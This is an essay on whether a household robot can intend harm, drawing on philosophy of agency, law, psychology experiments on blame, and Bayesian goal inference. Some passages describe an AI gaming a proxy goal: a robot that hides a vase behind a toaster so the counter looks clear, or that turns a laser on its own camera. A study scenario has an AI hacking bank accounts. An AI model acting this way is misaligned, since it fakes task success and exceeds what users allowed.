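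The Oxford philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks this difference in training determines which systems are agents. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) compares reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, with supervised learning, which trains it on examples of correct outputs and includes this kind of imitation. Both produce systems that respond selectively to their inputs, which is enough for agency on the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria. But reinforcement learning is also sensitive to an output's instrumental value, or what it makes possible later. A reward-trained robot can learn to push the vase now because the push makes the next reach easier. Butlin argues that a supervised system merely learns to give better outputs for individual inputs.

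The contrast holds for the two training methods but may not hold for the networks they produce. A network trained to match what thousands of people did in their kitchens might do better if it tracks what each person was trying to achieve, so it could learn something like a goal from examples alone. In principle, two robots trained by different methods could end up with identical weights. They would break the same vases in the same circumstances, so knowing which one had learned by reward would not help the owner predict what either will do. Engineers can also use both methods, training a network on demonstrations first and then refining it with rewards.

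Under either method, the robot's training history shows which goals it could plausibly have learned. Philosophers disagree about what else must be true for the robot to have been aiming at something.

### The goal that predicts best

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The *physical stance* uses its material make-up and the laws of physics, as when an engineer works out how far a worn elbow will let a robot's arm swing. In the *design stance*, a person assumes that the thing works as its makers intended, as most people do with an alarm clock. The *intentional stance* relies on what a rational agent in the thing's position would believe and want. Dennett recommended using whichever stance works best. A person could say that a thermostat believes the room is cold and wants it warmer, but this would add nothing to what the design stance already predicts.

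Suppose the owner thinks the robot wants a bare counter. She can then predict that it will use its left hand if its right is full, go back for an object it missed, and ignore a vase on the floor. If those predictions come true, the robot wanted the vase off the counter in Dennett's sense. If the arm swings wide in every room, even when there is nothing to clear away, she can predict more from the worn elbow, and assuming a desire doesn't help her predict anything else.

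This approach needs some protection against invented goals. Anyone can say that a robot that broke one vase wanted to break exactly one vase, and the description will fit perfectly. Attributing a goal is justified only if it predicts something new, and researchers have developed ways to measure how much a supposed goal improves prediction. The stance also assumes rationality, which is a harder problem that the philosopher Stephen Stich raised about people. If a badly trained robot pursues an ordinary goal clumsily, an observer who expects it to be rational may conclude that it is pursuing a strange goal well.

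Some critics object that a robot cannot really want anything because it has no inner life. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which discusses language models, treats beliefs and desires as less demanding to attribute than conscious experience and recommends more caution about attributing consciousness. If that is right, the robot could have been trying to get rid of the vase without feeling anything about it.

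*Interpretationism* ties goals even more tightly to behaviour. On this theory, having a belief or an intention is a matter of patterns in a system's behaviour as a whole, and no separate internal state has to correspond to it. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) applies the theory to language models. Simon Goldstein, who defends a version of it with Harvey Lederman, compared it with geology in a comment on the Substack newsletter pauldfr. The best geological theory includes tectonic plates, which he thinks is enough to make them real and not merely "as if" objects. Likewise, he argues, a system has beliefs and desires just when the best theory of its behaviour includes them. David Chalmers prefers the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire", which leave open whether the system has real beliefs and desires.

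For Goldstein and Lederman, then, the robot really wanted the vase gone if the best theory of its behaviour includes that desire, even if nobody can find the desire in the network. The newsletter's author replied that geologists infer plates as the causes of earthquakes and mountains, and he was unsure whether the same inference works for mental states without internal representations. The reply matters for repairs because an engineer who wants to stop the robot from clearing away vases has to change something in the machine, and she can't work out what to change from a desire that exists only as part of a theory.

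Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words need certain kinds of intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. If they are right, a language-model planner that writes "remove the vase" has not expressed an intention to remove it. The robot might still remove the vase, because the text can select a skill whether or not it means anything.

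### Requiring something inside

Other accounts consider a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations and robust dispositions to act on them. They argue that language models satisfy key conditions from several philosophical theories of representation, but they find the evidence on dispositions inconclusive. In the kitchen case, an investigator using their approach would first check whether the network represents the vase at all, and then whether the robot reliably acts to get the vase out of the way or pushes it one evening and leaves it alone the next for no apparent reason.

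Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, accepts that agency comes in several grades. Artificial systems that learn from reward meet plausible conditions for the minimal grade. Some also perform *forward search*, using a model of their surroundings to try out possible actions before taking one. Butlin thinks it reasonable to say that those systems can act for reasons.

Two robots could therefore push the same vase and deserve different verdicts. One simulates the push, finds that it opens a shorter route to the plate, and chooses it for that reason, so it moves the vase as a means of reaching the plate. The other does no search. It pushes because pushing in similar scenes led to higher scores over thousands of practice runs. The cleared route explains how it acquired the habit, but it computed nothing about a cleared route when it pushed the vase, so it might push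 a vase aside even with no plate behind it. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) requires more than Butlin's minimal grade, because it treats the ability to model the outcomes of alternative actions as the essential property of an agent. By that standard, the second robot is not an agent and cannot have meant to do anything.

These accounts give clear answers when engineers have built the search as a separate program. They are much harder to apply to a vision-language-action model, which might have learned something like a search within its weights or only a large collection of habits. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that researchers need ways to find an AI system's goals and models of the world because it is hard to understand the system without knowing them. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* warns that looking inside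 the network for beliefs or intentions is too fragile unless it is grounded in behaviour. If so, investigators who look for internal machinery must also observe what the robot does.

### The robot that shoots at blue

All of these positions allow that a trained machine might have goals. The blogger Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot that appears to have a goal but doesn't. It rolls forward, scanning its surroundings with a camera and measuring their colour. When the amount of blue passes a threshold, it fires a laser at the blue area. An observer would conclude that it was built to eliminate blue objects.

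Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram. Each time it enters, the robot shoots the hologram and ignores the projector. Next he fits a lens that reverses the colours. The robot doesn't resist the lens or correct for it, and starts shooting yellow things. Somebody could patch the description to say that the robot minimises whatever registers as blue except holograms, but Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve. He calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer." Any goal belonged to the people who built the robot, who perhaps wanted to attack an enemy in blue uniforms.

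The kitchen robot may be of the same kind. Its policy might amount to "object ahead, sweep left", in which case clearing the counter was the engineers' goal, not the robot's. The breakage would be an unforeseen side effect of a movement with no aim. If someone glued the vase to the counter, the robot might keep sweeping at it for hours.

Alexander can be certain that his robot has no goal because he wrote its whole program into the story. Nobody has a comparable description of a trained network, so his example shows only that behaviour can look purposeful without being so, though it also suggests how to check. One commenter on the essay observed that the robot's decisions do not depend on how they affect the future. Another proposed a criterion based on this, that an outcome is a goal to the extent that the action's effect on it explains the action. This is close to the formal test of intention,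 which is whether the agent would have acted differently if the outcome had been guaranteed.

In the same discussion, Wei Dai imagined a robot that behaves like Alexander's but does plan. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that a cell will change colour when shot, and gives blue cells a low score. The real world is not a grid of coloured cells, so it is unclear what the robot's preference means outside the model. One commenter thought the robot would want to avoid *seeing* blue, so it might turn the laser on its own camera. A kitchen robot could have a similar problem if its model treats a counter as clear whenever the camera shows nothing on it. Pushing the vase behind the toaster would then satisfy the robot's goal as well as putting the vase away.

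### Several drives in one network

Alexander jokes that his robot, once fitted with the lens, could consult someone who would explain that it contains two agents, one against blue and one against yellow, which might agree to take alternate days. The joke raises a serious objection. One network can contain conflicting tendencies without any single agent to settle between them, so "the robot" may be the wrong thing to ask about.

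Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, observed something similar in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. They had it navigate small mazes laid out as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the exit in every run. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the exit in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of them, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

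Another maze had two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key. The model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the exit 71.4 per cent of the time, against 75.5 per cent in the same maze without a key, but with about a hundred pairs of runs that difference could be due to chance. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the goal in the instructions conflicted with an association from training, since keys in games usually mean progress. The model does seem to favour the route with the key, but a single goal combined with a bad habit would produce the same figures.

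In a robot, the owner's instruction to be careful might conflict with a brisk sweep that the robot practised many thousands of times. Separate parts of the robot might also conflict, as when a language-model planner selects "pick up the plate" and the network that moves the arm pushes the vase aside on the way. The question "Did the robot mean to?" then has no single answer, but an investigator can still ask what each part contributed.

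People also have conflicting motives, and we still ask what they intended. But a person remains the same person from day to day, and it is less obvious what remains the same in a language model. In a comment on pauldfr, Goldstein suggests treating each conversation as its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires, and attributes some of the confusion to looking for one set for the entire model. *Tools Agents and Sycophantic Things* describes a similar practice, in which users take the intentional stance towards a single conversation and assume no lasting self behind it.

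Applied to the kitchen robot, this would make the agent something like the network doing one evening's job under one instruction. The owner could then learn what the robot wanted last night and still not know what it will want tomorrow, when she gives it a different instruction. A habit in the weights, by contrast, can show up in every job and in every robot that runs the same network. A manufacturer deciding whether to recall its robots therefore has more reason to look for such a habit than to determine what one robot wanted on one evening.

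### Law without intentions

A court might be able to decide who pays for the vase without answering any of these questions. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, assume that AI programs, at least current ones, do not have intentions in the way that humans do. If liability depends on intention, a company could escape it by using a program instead of an employee. They propose that the law presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The responsible parties would always be the people who design, maintain and use the program, and their companies. The law would judge those people by objective standards such as reasonable care, whatever was going on inside the program.

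In their main argument, Ayres and Balkin say the best reason for the law to consider a person's state of mind is that doing so protects liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in cases about online threats to show that the speaker understood the threatening nature of the words, because people who fear prosecution may censor their own lawful speech. A program has no liberty to protect and will not censor itself out of fear, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection.

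Under their presumption, foreseeable breakage would count as intended, so it would make no legal difference whether the vase stood on the robot's route and was broken as a means, or stood beside it and was broken as a side effect. The owner would ask instead whether the maker had tested the arm among glassware and warned buyers about the risk. If one company trained the basic network, another adapted it and a third supplied the finished product, each would owe a duty that matched its role. The worry that led English law to abandon a similar presumption about people has less force here, because the robot would not be convicted and Ayres and Balkin judge the humans by whether they acted reasonably.

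The proposal would probably change little in the case of the broken vase. Ayres and Balkin work through defamation and copyright, where a defendant's state of mind can affect liability or damages. But the vase's owner can usually rely on negligence or product liability, neither of which requires intention. Because the presumption is a rule for deciding who bears a loss, it doesn't show what the robot was aiming at, and the maker still has to find that out before choosing a repair.

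Other writers argue that intention still matters. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that future military robots could act on internal beliefs, desires and values, and could deserve blame for what they do, though it concedes that such machines are a long way off. It discusses the philosopher Robert Sparrow's case of an autonomous aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. In one version, the aircraft fails to perceive that they are all surrendering. In the other, it perceives this but kills them anyway because an earlier surrender had been a trick. A rule based only on foreseeable harm could treat the two versions alike.

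As a less drastic alternative to punishing machines, *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) sets out factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. It draws on experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies. If a court gave weight to such persistence, it would matter whether the robot pushed the vase again after the first knock left it upright.

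## How onlookers judge robots that do harm

The owner and her guest will decide whether the robot meant to break the vase long before a court or an engineer looks into it. Psychologists study such judgments mostly by giving volunteers a short story, a picture or a video and asking them to rate what happened. The ratings are evidence about how people judge robots. They can't usually show whether people are right about a robot's goals, because the robot in most of these experiments is fictional and has none. But researchers can change one detail of a story and see whether the ratings change. An investigator who has to rely on witnesses can then ask whether the details that sway people were relevant to the real robot's goal.

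### What people count as intentional

In the 1990s Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe asked people what it means to do something intentionally. People mentioned four ingredients: a desire for the outcome, a belief that the action will lead to it, an intention to act, and awareness of what one is doing. When they judged particular cases they also expected skill, so a beginner who hits the bullseye by luck doesn't count as having hit it intentionally. *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality* (Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the first of these studies with 46 people and then with 817. As in the original, people largely agreed about which actions are intentional, whether or not they were given a definition.

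By that list, the robot broke the vase intentionally only if it wanted the vase broken, so breaking it as a mere side effect would not be intentional. Malle and Knobe drew this conclusion at the time, but Knobe later decided that they had been too hasty.

*Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe, 2003) describes an experiment with 78 people in a Manhattan park. Half of them read a story in which a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants as much profit as he can get. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. Of these readers, 82 per cent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. The other half read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and 77 per cent of them said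 he did not help it intentionally. Answers split in a similar way among 42 people who read about a lieutenant sending soldiers up a hill, without caring that this would put them into the line of fire in one version or take them out of it in the other.

This pattern is now known as the *Knobe effect*. The review *The Knobe Effect* lists replications with other stories, cultures and age groups. On a scale from 0 to 6, Knobe's volunteers gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 for blame and the helpful ones only 1.4 for praise. He suggested that this difference might explain the difference in their judgments of intent.

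Under Ward and colleagues' formal test, both effects on the environment are side effects, because the chairman would have started the programme even if the same change had been coming anyway. So most people apply the word "intentionally" to some outcomes that the test excludes. They seem to treat the noun differently. Knobe and Burra observe in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action* that people ascribe an *intention* based on what they think was in the agent's mind, but that their use of "intentionally" also depends on whether the behaviour was good or bad. A witness might therefore deny that the robot had any intention of breaking the vase and still say that it broke the vase intentionally, so anyone who takes witness statements needs to know which question the witness was answering.

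This usage may be more sensible than it first appears. Quillien and German propose in *A simple definition of 'intentionally'* that people call an outcome intentional to the extent that it depended on how much the agent wanted it to happen or not. A chairman who cared about the environment would probably have cancelled the harmful programme, so the harm depended on his not caring. He would have started the helpful programme whether or not he cared. The same reasoning applies to a robot that knocks over a vase because its reward covers only speed. A guest who says the robot broke the vase "intentionally" may have noticed that a robot trained to protect vases would have moved more carefully. She would be wrong only if she inferred that it was aiming at the vase.

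Houlihan, Xiao and Phillips (2024) report in *Contextual dependence of the "Knobe effect"* that the effect can reverse when people contrast what happened with a different alternative.

### The pull towards "on purpose"

The chairman knew what his programme would do, but witnesses to a breakage often can't tell whether anyone knew it would happen. Some psychologists think that in such cases people assume intention unless something stops them. Evelyn Rosset tested this *intentionality bias* in *It's no accident* (2008) with sentences such as "He set the house on fire", which could describe either an accident or a deliberate act. Volunteers who had to answer quickly judged significantly more of the acts to be deliberate than volunteers who could take their time. In another of her studies, people who judged whether 12 sentences described intentional acts remembered more of the unintentional ones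 than people who judged whether the sentences were pleasant. Rosset concluded from her three studies that adults implicitly infer intention in all behaviour. The website Shortcogs describes a later experiment in which alcohol had a similar effect to hurry, perhaps because drunk people also find it harder to set aside their first interpretation.

Other researchers did not find the effect. In *Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones* (2012), people under time pressure were no more likely than others to call an ambiguous act intentional, and they responded faster to unintentional acts than to intentional ones. The bias may depend on the sentences researchers choose. In any case, time pressure matters more for what the guest shouts when the vase falls than for what she tells an investigator a week later.

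In *Intentionality Attribution to Social Robots*, Katarzyna Zerka (2023) compared judgments of humans with judgments of robots that had few or many human features, and put some volunteers under time pressure. The bias toward seeing ambiguous accidents as intentional was at least as strong for robots as for humans. Zerka suggests this is because people think of a robot as a deliberate, programmed machine that was meant to do whatever it does, not because they credit it with human feelings.

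If she is right, "on purpose" may refer to the programmer's purpose. That interpretation is reasonable for a scripted routine but poor for a trained network, and it doesn't account for harm caused by a worn elbow joint.

People may go on attributing choices to a robot even after being told that something outside it caused its behaviour. Psychologists use the term *correspondence bias* for the tendency to explain what someone does by their character or choices, even when circumstances forced it on them. *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* reports that the bias extends to robots, and that people held a robot's own disposition more responsible for its behaviour than a human's. According to a summary by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi in *Exploring the Influence of Human‑Likeness on Attributing Intentionality to Robot Errors*, observers still attributed a choice to the robot, a humanoid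 called Pepper, after the experiment had made clear that its actions were programmed, and they did so more strongly when it expressed an unpopular opinion.

### The chairman's story with a robot in it

In *You Did That on Purpose!*, Kegel and Ghanem (2024) tested for the Knobe effect with a human, a humanoid robot and an android. A humanoid is shaped roughly like a person but is plainly a machine, such as the Unitree G1. An android is built to look like a real human. They found the effect for the human and the android but not for the humanoid, and they suggest that it will matter more as robots come to look more like people. None of the existing explanations they tested could account for the android result.

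The missing effect for the humanoid means only that people rated its good and bad side effects about equally. They may still have thought it could act intentionally. The result doesn't conflict with the reactions of viewers who were sure the robot in Urumqi knew what it was doing, because those viewers were judging a kick rather than a side effect of some other plan.

The wording of a story also seems to affect these judgments. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (O'Reilly, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2025) reports seven experiments with stories about humans and robots. When the stories described what the agent thought or cared about, people rated a human's action as more intentional, and the human as more responsible, if the consequences were bad. A robot was also rated as more responsible for bad consequences, but its intention ratings did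 not differ. Once the researchers removed the mental descriptions and clarified the question about responsibility, people instead saw more intention, and gave more praise, when the consequences were good, for both humans and robots.

O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that people default to charitable explanations when a story doesn't mention a culpable state of mind. Knobe's chairman says he doesn't care about the environment, so readers can't explain his actions charitably. O'Reilly's team also changed the question about responsibility, and the clearer wording may explain some of the shift in those ratings. Still, the later stories are closer to what a witness in the kitchen knows, because nobody tells someone who sees the vase fall what the robot cared about. People who read afterwards that the robot "attacked" the vase are in the same position as Knobe's volunteers.

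*Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, a set of experiments by the psychologist Aleksandra Swiderska and the computer scientist Dennis Küster, seems to contradict this. They described the same robot's actions to all readers and its internal states to only some, and the difference in wording had no significant effect. But they stated plainly in half of the stories that the robot attacked a man, so the wording had less room to affect readers' judgments. With 125 readers divided among four stories, they could also have missed a small effect.

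### Watching a robot kick an old man

In the first experiment in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (Swiderska and Küster, 2020), people read about a care robot and an elderly man who trips. In one version the robot attacks him, and in the other it fails to support him. On a scale from 1 (definitely accidental) to 7 (definitely intentional), they rated the attack only 2.86 on average and the failure 2.40, a difference that could be due to chance.

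Pictures and animations produced much more confident judgments. In the second experiment, 112 people saw a still image of the robot with the falling man. Their average rating was 5.89 when the robot was attacking him with a club, 4.71 when it was reaching out to him and 4.92 when it did nothing. In the third, 129 people watched a short animation in which a robot or a human either kicked the man in the back or ran over and knelt beside him as he fell. The kick scored 6.30 and the attempt to help 4.52, and scores did not differ significantly between the robot and the human.

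The three experiments did not present exactly the same events, so they can't prove that seeing an attack convinces people more than reading about one, but they do suggest that film can make an onlooker very sure of a robot's intent. The animators designed their kick to look malicious, and viewers saw it that way. A stored routine, which is probably what ran in Urumqi, could look almost the same to a bystander.

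Swiderska and Küster mainly studied how much mind people see in a harmful robot. The theory of *moral typecasting* holds that people see anyone who does a moral deed, good or bad, as especially capable of planning and acting. A rival theory predicts *dehumanization*, in which people deny wrongdoers some human qualities. The results favoured dehumanization. Readers attributed less agency and consciousness to the robot that attacked than to the one that failed to help. In the animations, malevolent figures, both human and robot, scored lower than benevolent ones on agency, consciousness and the capacity for feelings. The results were weaker for still images, where the ratings differed only on the capacity for feelings.

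The same viewers who were surest that the kick was deliberate saw less of a mind behind it. One reason may be that the agency scale measured whether viewers thought the robot understood other people and could tell right from wrong. Someone who has just watched it kick an old man may think it can do neither, but still believe it can plan. Asking witnesses whether a robot has a mind is therefore a poor way for its owner to find out whether they think it acted deliberately. Viewers also thought the man suffered slightly less when he was with a robot than with a human (5.68 against 6.09 out of 7).

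### Dropping a toy and throwing it away

In *When robots appear to have a mind*, Sophie van der Woerdt and Pim Haselager showed 63 participants videos of a real robot, the small humanoid NAO, failing at tasks. The robot seemed either unable to do the task or unwilling to try, and each participant watched seven failures of only one kind. In one scene, NAO had to put a toy giraffe in a box. Some viewers saw the giraffe slip from its hands on the way, while others saw the robot grip it properly and then throw it away. Viewers rated the robot that seemed not to try higher for agency, a measure of its control over the situation and its ability to make its own decisions (2.80 out of 5, against 2.12 for the clumsy one). They also blamed it more (2.04 against 1.55).

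Even the robot that threw things away scored below the middle of the scale, and about a third of the answers across the agency and other ratings were "not at all" or its equivalent. Viewers were more disappointed in this robot, but they were no angrier at it and no more inclined to sell it or put it away. By contrast, people usually get angry when another person obviously isn't trying.

Van der Woerdt and Haselager doubt that effort is the whole explanation, because the robot that threw the toys was also harder to predict. When they adjusted for how surprising viewers had found it, the difference in perceived agency shrank and the differences in blame and disappointment disappeared, so viewers may have been reacting to surprise. Surprise would be a poor guide to whether the kitchen robot acted on purpose, since a failing joint can fling an arm out as unexpectedly as a decision can. The movement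 itself is also weak evidence of a robot's goals, because the researchers had arranged both kinds of failure and the robot that "didn't try" was doing what they had set it up to do.

### How blame is shared

Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer compared robots with people in the same role. In their story, Jarvis manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is a human employee, a company or a robot "who can take his own decisions". He either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Then either a dry season makes many people ill or heavy rain removes the danger. Each of 513 American participants read one of the twelve versions.

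In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), Jarvis's knowledge affected people's judgments far more than whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. People judged the action wrong if Jarvis knew about the pollution and not wrong otherwise, with no significant overall difference between the three. They also attributed about the same knowledge to each. Stuart and Kneer suspected that people might be speaking loosely about the robot, so they let them say instead that Jarvis "knew" in inverted commas, had information or was aware. People did not prefer these more cautious wordings for the robot.

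Readers of a story can be told that the robot knew, but witnesses in a real kitchen have to guess whether it did, and this fact influences blame the most.

The robot did get less blame than the human or the company when the pollution made people ill. Oddly, it also got less blame than the same robot did when rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that once somebody has been hurt, people look for a human who can be held accountable instead of the machine. They also suggest that people blame others partly to teach them, and turn to the human when the lesson is serious. The difference between the two outcomes was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it didn't, so the finding needs repeating. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* compared a robot pilot with a human one in the United States, Japan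 and Germany, and people again judged the action about equally wrong. They held the robot less responsible, though its average rating was still above the middle of the scale.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, by María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado (March 2026), seems to have found the opposite. In the first of its five studies, 50 people read about an AI system that hacked into bank accounts after a user told it to make money. On scales from 0 to 100, they gave the AI 78.4 for blame and the user 45. They also rated the AI higher as a cause of the losses, at 80.4 against 42.2 for the user. A second study, with about 160 people, varied which choices the user had made and which the AI had made.

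| Who chose the goal and the method | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose both | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The conflict with Stuart and Kneer mostly disappears when we compare a human and an AI that did the same thing. In the first study, the user gave a harmless instruction and the AI committed a crime. Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles in their third study, so that an AI told a human to make money and the human decided to hack the banks. The human hacker scored about 94 for blame, some 20 points more than the AI hacker had, so people again blamed the machine less for the same act.

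Adding characters to the story also changed the result. When Carro and Lagnado added the company that had developed the AI, people blamed the user less, but their ratings of the AI barely changed. When they split the AI into a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out, the user's blame fell from 49.7 to 28.2, although the user had done nothing different. The tool scored higher than the model that directed it. The kitchen robot could also be described as either "the robot" or a planner plus a network that moves the arm, and the manufacturer's choice of description may affect how much blame its customers get. However, the study used stories about software, read by people in Britain and the United States, and nobody has shown that the figures apply to physical robots.

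### Stories and real encounters

People may judge a robot differently when it does something to them. Van der Woerdt and Haselager mention an experiment by Peter Kahn and colleagues in which a robot wrongly scored people's performance in a game and so cost them a $20 prize. Sixty-five per cent of them held the robot morally accountable to some degree. Esposito and colleagues describe experiments in which humanoid robots cheated at games and players became much more inclined to attribute intentions to them. In a musical task with the humanoid iCub, people attributed an obviously mechanical fault to the robot's design, but when it made a mistake that a person might make, they thought of it in mental terms.

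That last result is encouraging because it suggests that people can recognise some malfunctions. It also means that a fault that looks like human behaviour will probably mislead them.

The effect of a robot's appearance is less clear. Van der Woerdt and Haselager describe studies by Malle and colleagues in which people saw drawings of agents facing a moral dilemma and blamed a humanoid robot about as much as a human, but a mechanical-looking robot much less. A decision in a dilemma isn't an error, though, and Esposito and colleagues reported in 2025 that nobody had yet directly compared a human-like robot with a mechanical one making the same mistake. What people have heard about a robot can also matter. *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* found that emotional background information can make a robot seem more intentional, in people's explicit ratings and in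 their brains' automatic responses to its face. It warns that people may then hold the robot morally responsible when they shouldn't.

If a manufacturer gave the kitchen robot a lifelike face but left its network unchanged, the arm would take the same path and break the vase in the same way. But Kegel and Ghanem's results suggest the guest might be more likely to call the breakage intentional, unless the designers also added a display that helped her see what the robot was doing.

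## What can be inferred from watching the robot

Suppose a security camera in the kitchen filmed the whole evening. An investigator can replay the arm's path as often as she likes, so she doesn't have to rely on what the owner and the guest think they saw. But the robot's behaviour is still her only evidence. She has to infer which goal best explains the arm's movements, without looking inside the network or setting up the kitchen again.

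### Planning in reverse

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives a formal account of how people infer goals from actions. In its opening example, a woman walking down a street stops, turns round and runs the other way. An observer might think she changed her mind about where to go, or that she had just posted a letter and was hurrying to her next errand. Baker and colleagues call this kind of inference *inverse planning* because the observer works out the goal from the actions, whereas a planner works out the actions from the goal.

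The observer needs a list of possible goals and a *prior* for each, which is the probability she gives it before seeing what the agent does. She also needs a model of planning, from which she can work out how probable the actions would be if the agent had a given goal. Bayes' rule combines them:

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{actions, surroundings})\;\propto\;P(\text{actions}\mid\text{goal, surroundings})\times P(\text{goal}\mid\text{surroundings})$$

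The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer does the multiplication for every goal on the list, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to 1. The result for each goal is its *posterior*.

Baker and colleagues tested the idea with animations of a figure moving through a simple maze towards one of several objects. In their model of planning, each step carries a small penalty until the figure reaches its goal, so a rational figure takes the shortest route. The figure can make mistakes, but those with larger penalties are less likely. If it walks straight past the nearest object, it probably wanted a different one. Volunteers' judgments quantitatively supported the view that people infer goals in roughly this way, at least in mazes.

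The model also assumes that the figure can see the entire maze. That is harmless in a cartoon, but in the kitchen it would rule out the likely explanation that the robot didn't see the vase. If the investigator assumes the robot saw it and the arm went straight through it, she can only conclude that the robot wanted to break the vase or didn't mind doing so. Baker and colleagues sketched a fuller model in which an agent's beliefs depend on what it can perceive, but they did not build it.

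Engineers try to infer goals from behaviour by running reinforcement learning in reverse. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) started from a policy and tried to recover the reward, assuming the behaviour was optimal. They suggested that the method could help a machine learn a task from an expert, or help scientists find out what a natural system is optimising. A home robot might use it to learn what its owner wants in a tidy kitchen, and an investigator could use it to infer the robot's own goals.

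### One broken vase, then three

The invented figures below show what the investigator can and can't infer from repeated accidents. She considers three explanations. The robot may be clearing up quickly and carelessly, its goal may be to break the vase, or its camera may have a blind spot.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of hitting a vase | Posterior after one hit | Posterior after three hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
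| Clear up fast | 0.94 | 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Break the vase | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| The camera has a blind spot | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.53 |

After one hit, she multiplies each prior by the chance of a hit, which gives 0.282, 0.009 and 0.045, and then divides each by their total, 0.336, to get the posteriors. Haste is still by far the best explanation. After three independent hits, a blind spot is more likely than not, because a robot that is merely in a hurry would hit all three times with a probability of only 0.3³, or 0.027, against 0.729 for either of the other explanations.

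Malice has also become more likely, but its odds relative to the blind spot are still 1 to 5 after three broken vases, the same as before the robot broke anything, because a hit is equally likely under both explanations. Ten hits would almost rule out haste but leave those odds unchanged. However many vases the robot breaks, the probability that it wants to break them can approach 1 in 6 but never exceed it.

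The ratio therefore comes entirely from the priors. A guest who started out thinking malice five times as likely as a blind spot would also still think so after any number of breakages, and would probably feel that each one confirmed it. If people do tend to see accidents as deliberate, that tendency could do lasting damage in cases like this.

To tell whether the robot broke the vase on purpose or failed to see it, the investigator needs evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other. She could get it by changing the scene, and designers can help by making the robot move in ways that reveal its target early. But an ordinary recording may already contain some, because it shows the arm's path as well as the collision. If the robot's camera missed the vase, the arm should travel as though the vase weren't there, whereas a robot that was trying to hit the vase might leave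 the direct route to the plate to reach it. Suppose a robot that wants to break vases would make such a detour 60 per cent of the time, and a robot with a blind spot only 2 per cent of the time. Seeing one detour would then raise the odds that the robot did it on purpose from 1:5 to 6:1.

The calculation also assumes that the three hits were independent, but they may not have been if they happened on the same counter. The figure of 0.3 may mean that the fast route always runs through the vase in three kitchens out of ten and never does in the other seven. If the figures of 0.9 work in the same way, the second and third hits in one kitchen leave the posteriors where they were after the first. The list of explanations may also be incomplete. It leaves out the worn elbow and the remote operator, and the three posteriors will add up to 1 even if none of the explanations is true.

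### Mistakes and preferences

Ng and Russell began by describing all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and there are always many. If every outcome earns zero, for example, no policy does better than any other, so whatever the robot did was optimal. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change which outcomes the robot prefers. An investigator can also remove some of the ambiguity by watching an optimal agent in enough different surroundings.

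It is harder to deal with an agent that makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the explanation of behaviour into a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the agent's skill, errors and biases. They write about people, but the argument applies to robots too. They point out that for any behaviour and any reward whatever, there is some planner that connects the two. Even an investigator who knew what the robot would do in every possible situation could not work out from this alone what it wanted. All of these explanations would fit perfectly:

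- The robot wants to make exactly the movements it makes, and always picks the best action.
- The robot wants nothing, and its planner produces those movements whatever the reward is.
- The robot wants to avoid exactly the movements it makes, and always picks the worst action.

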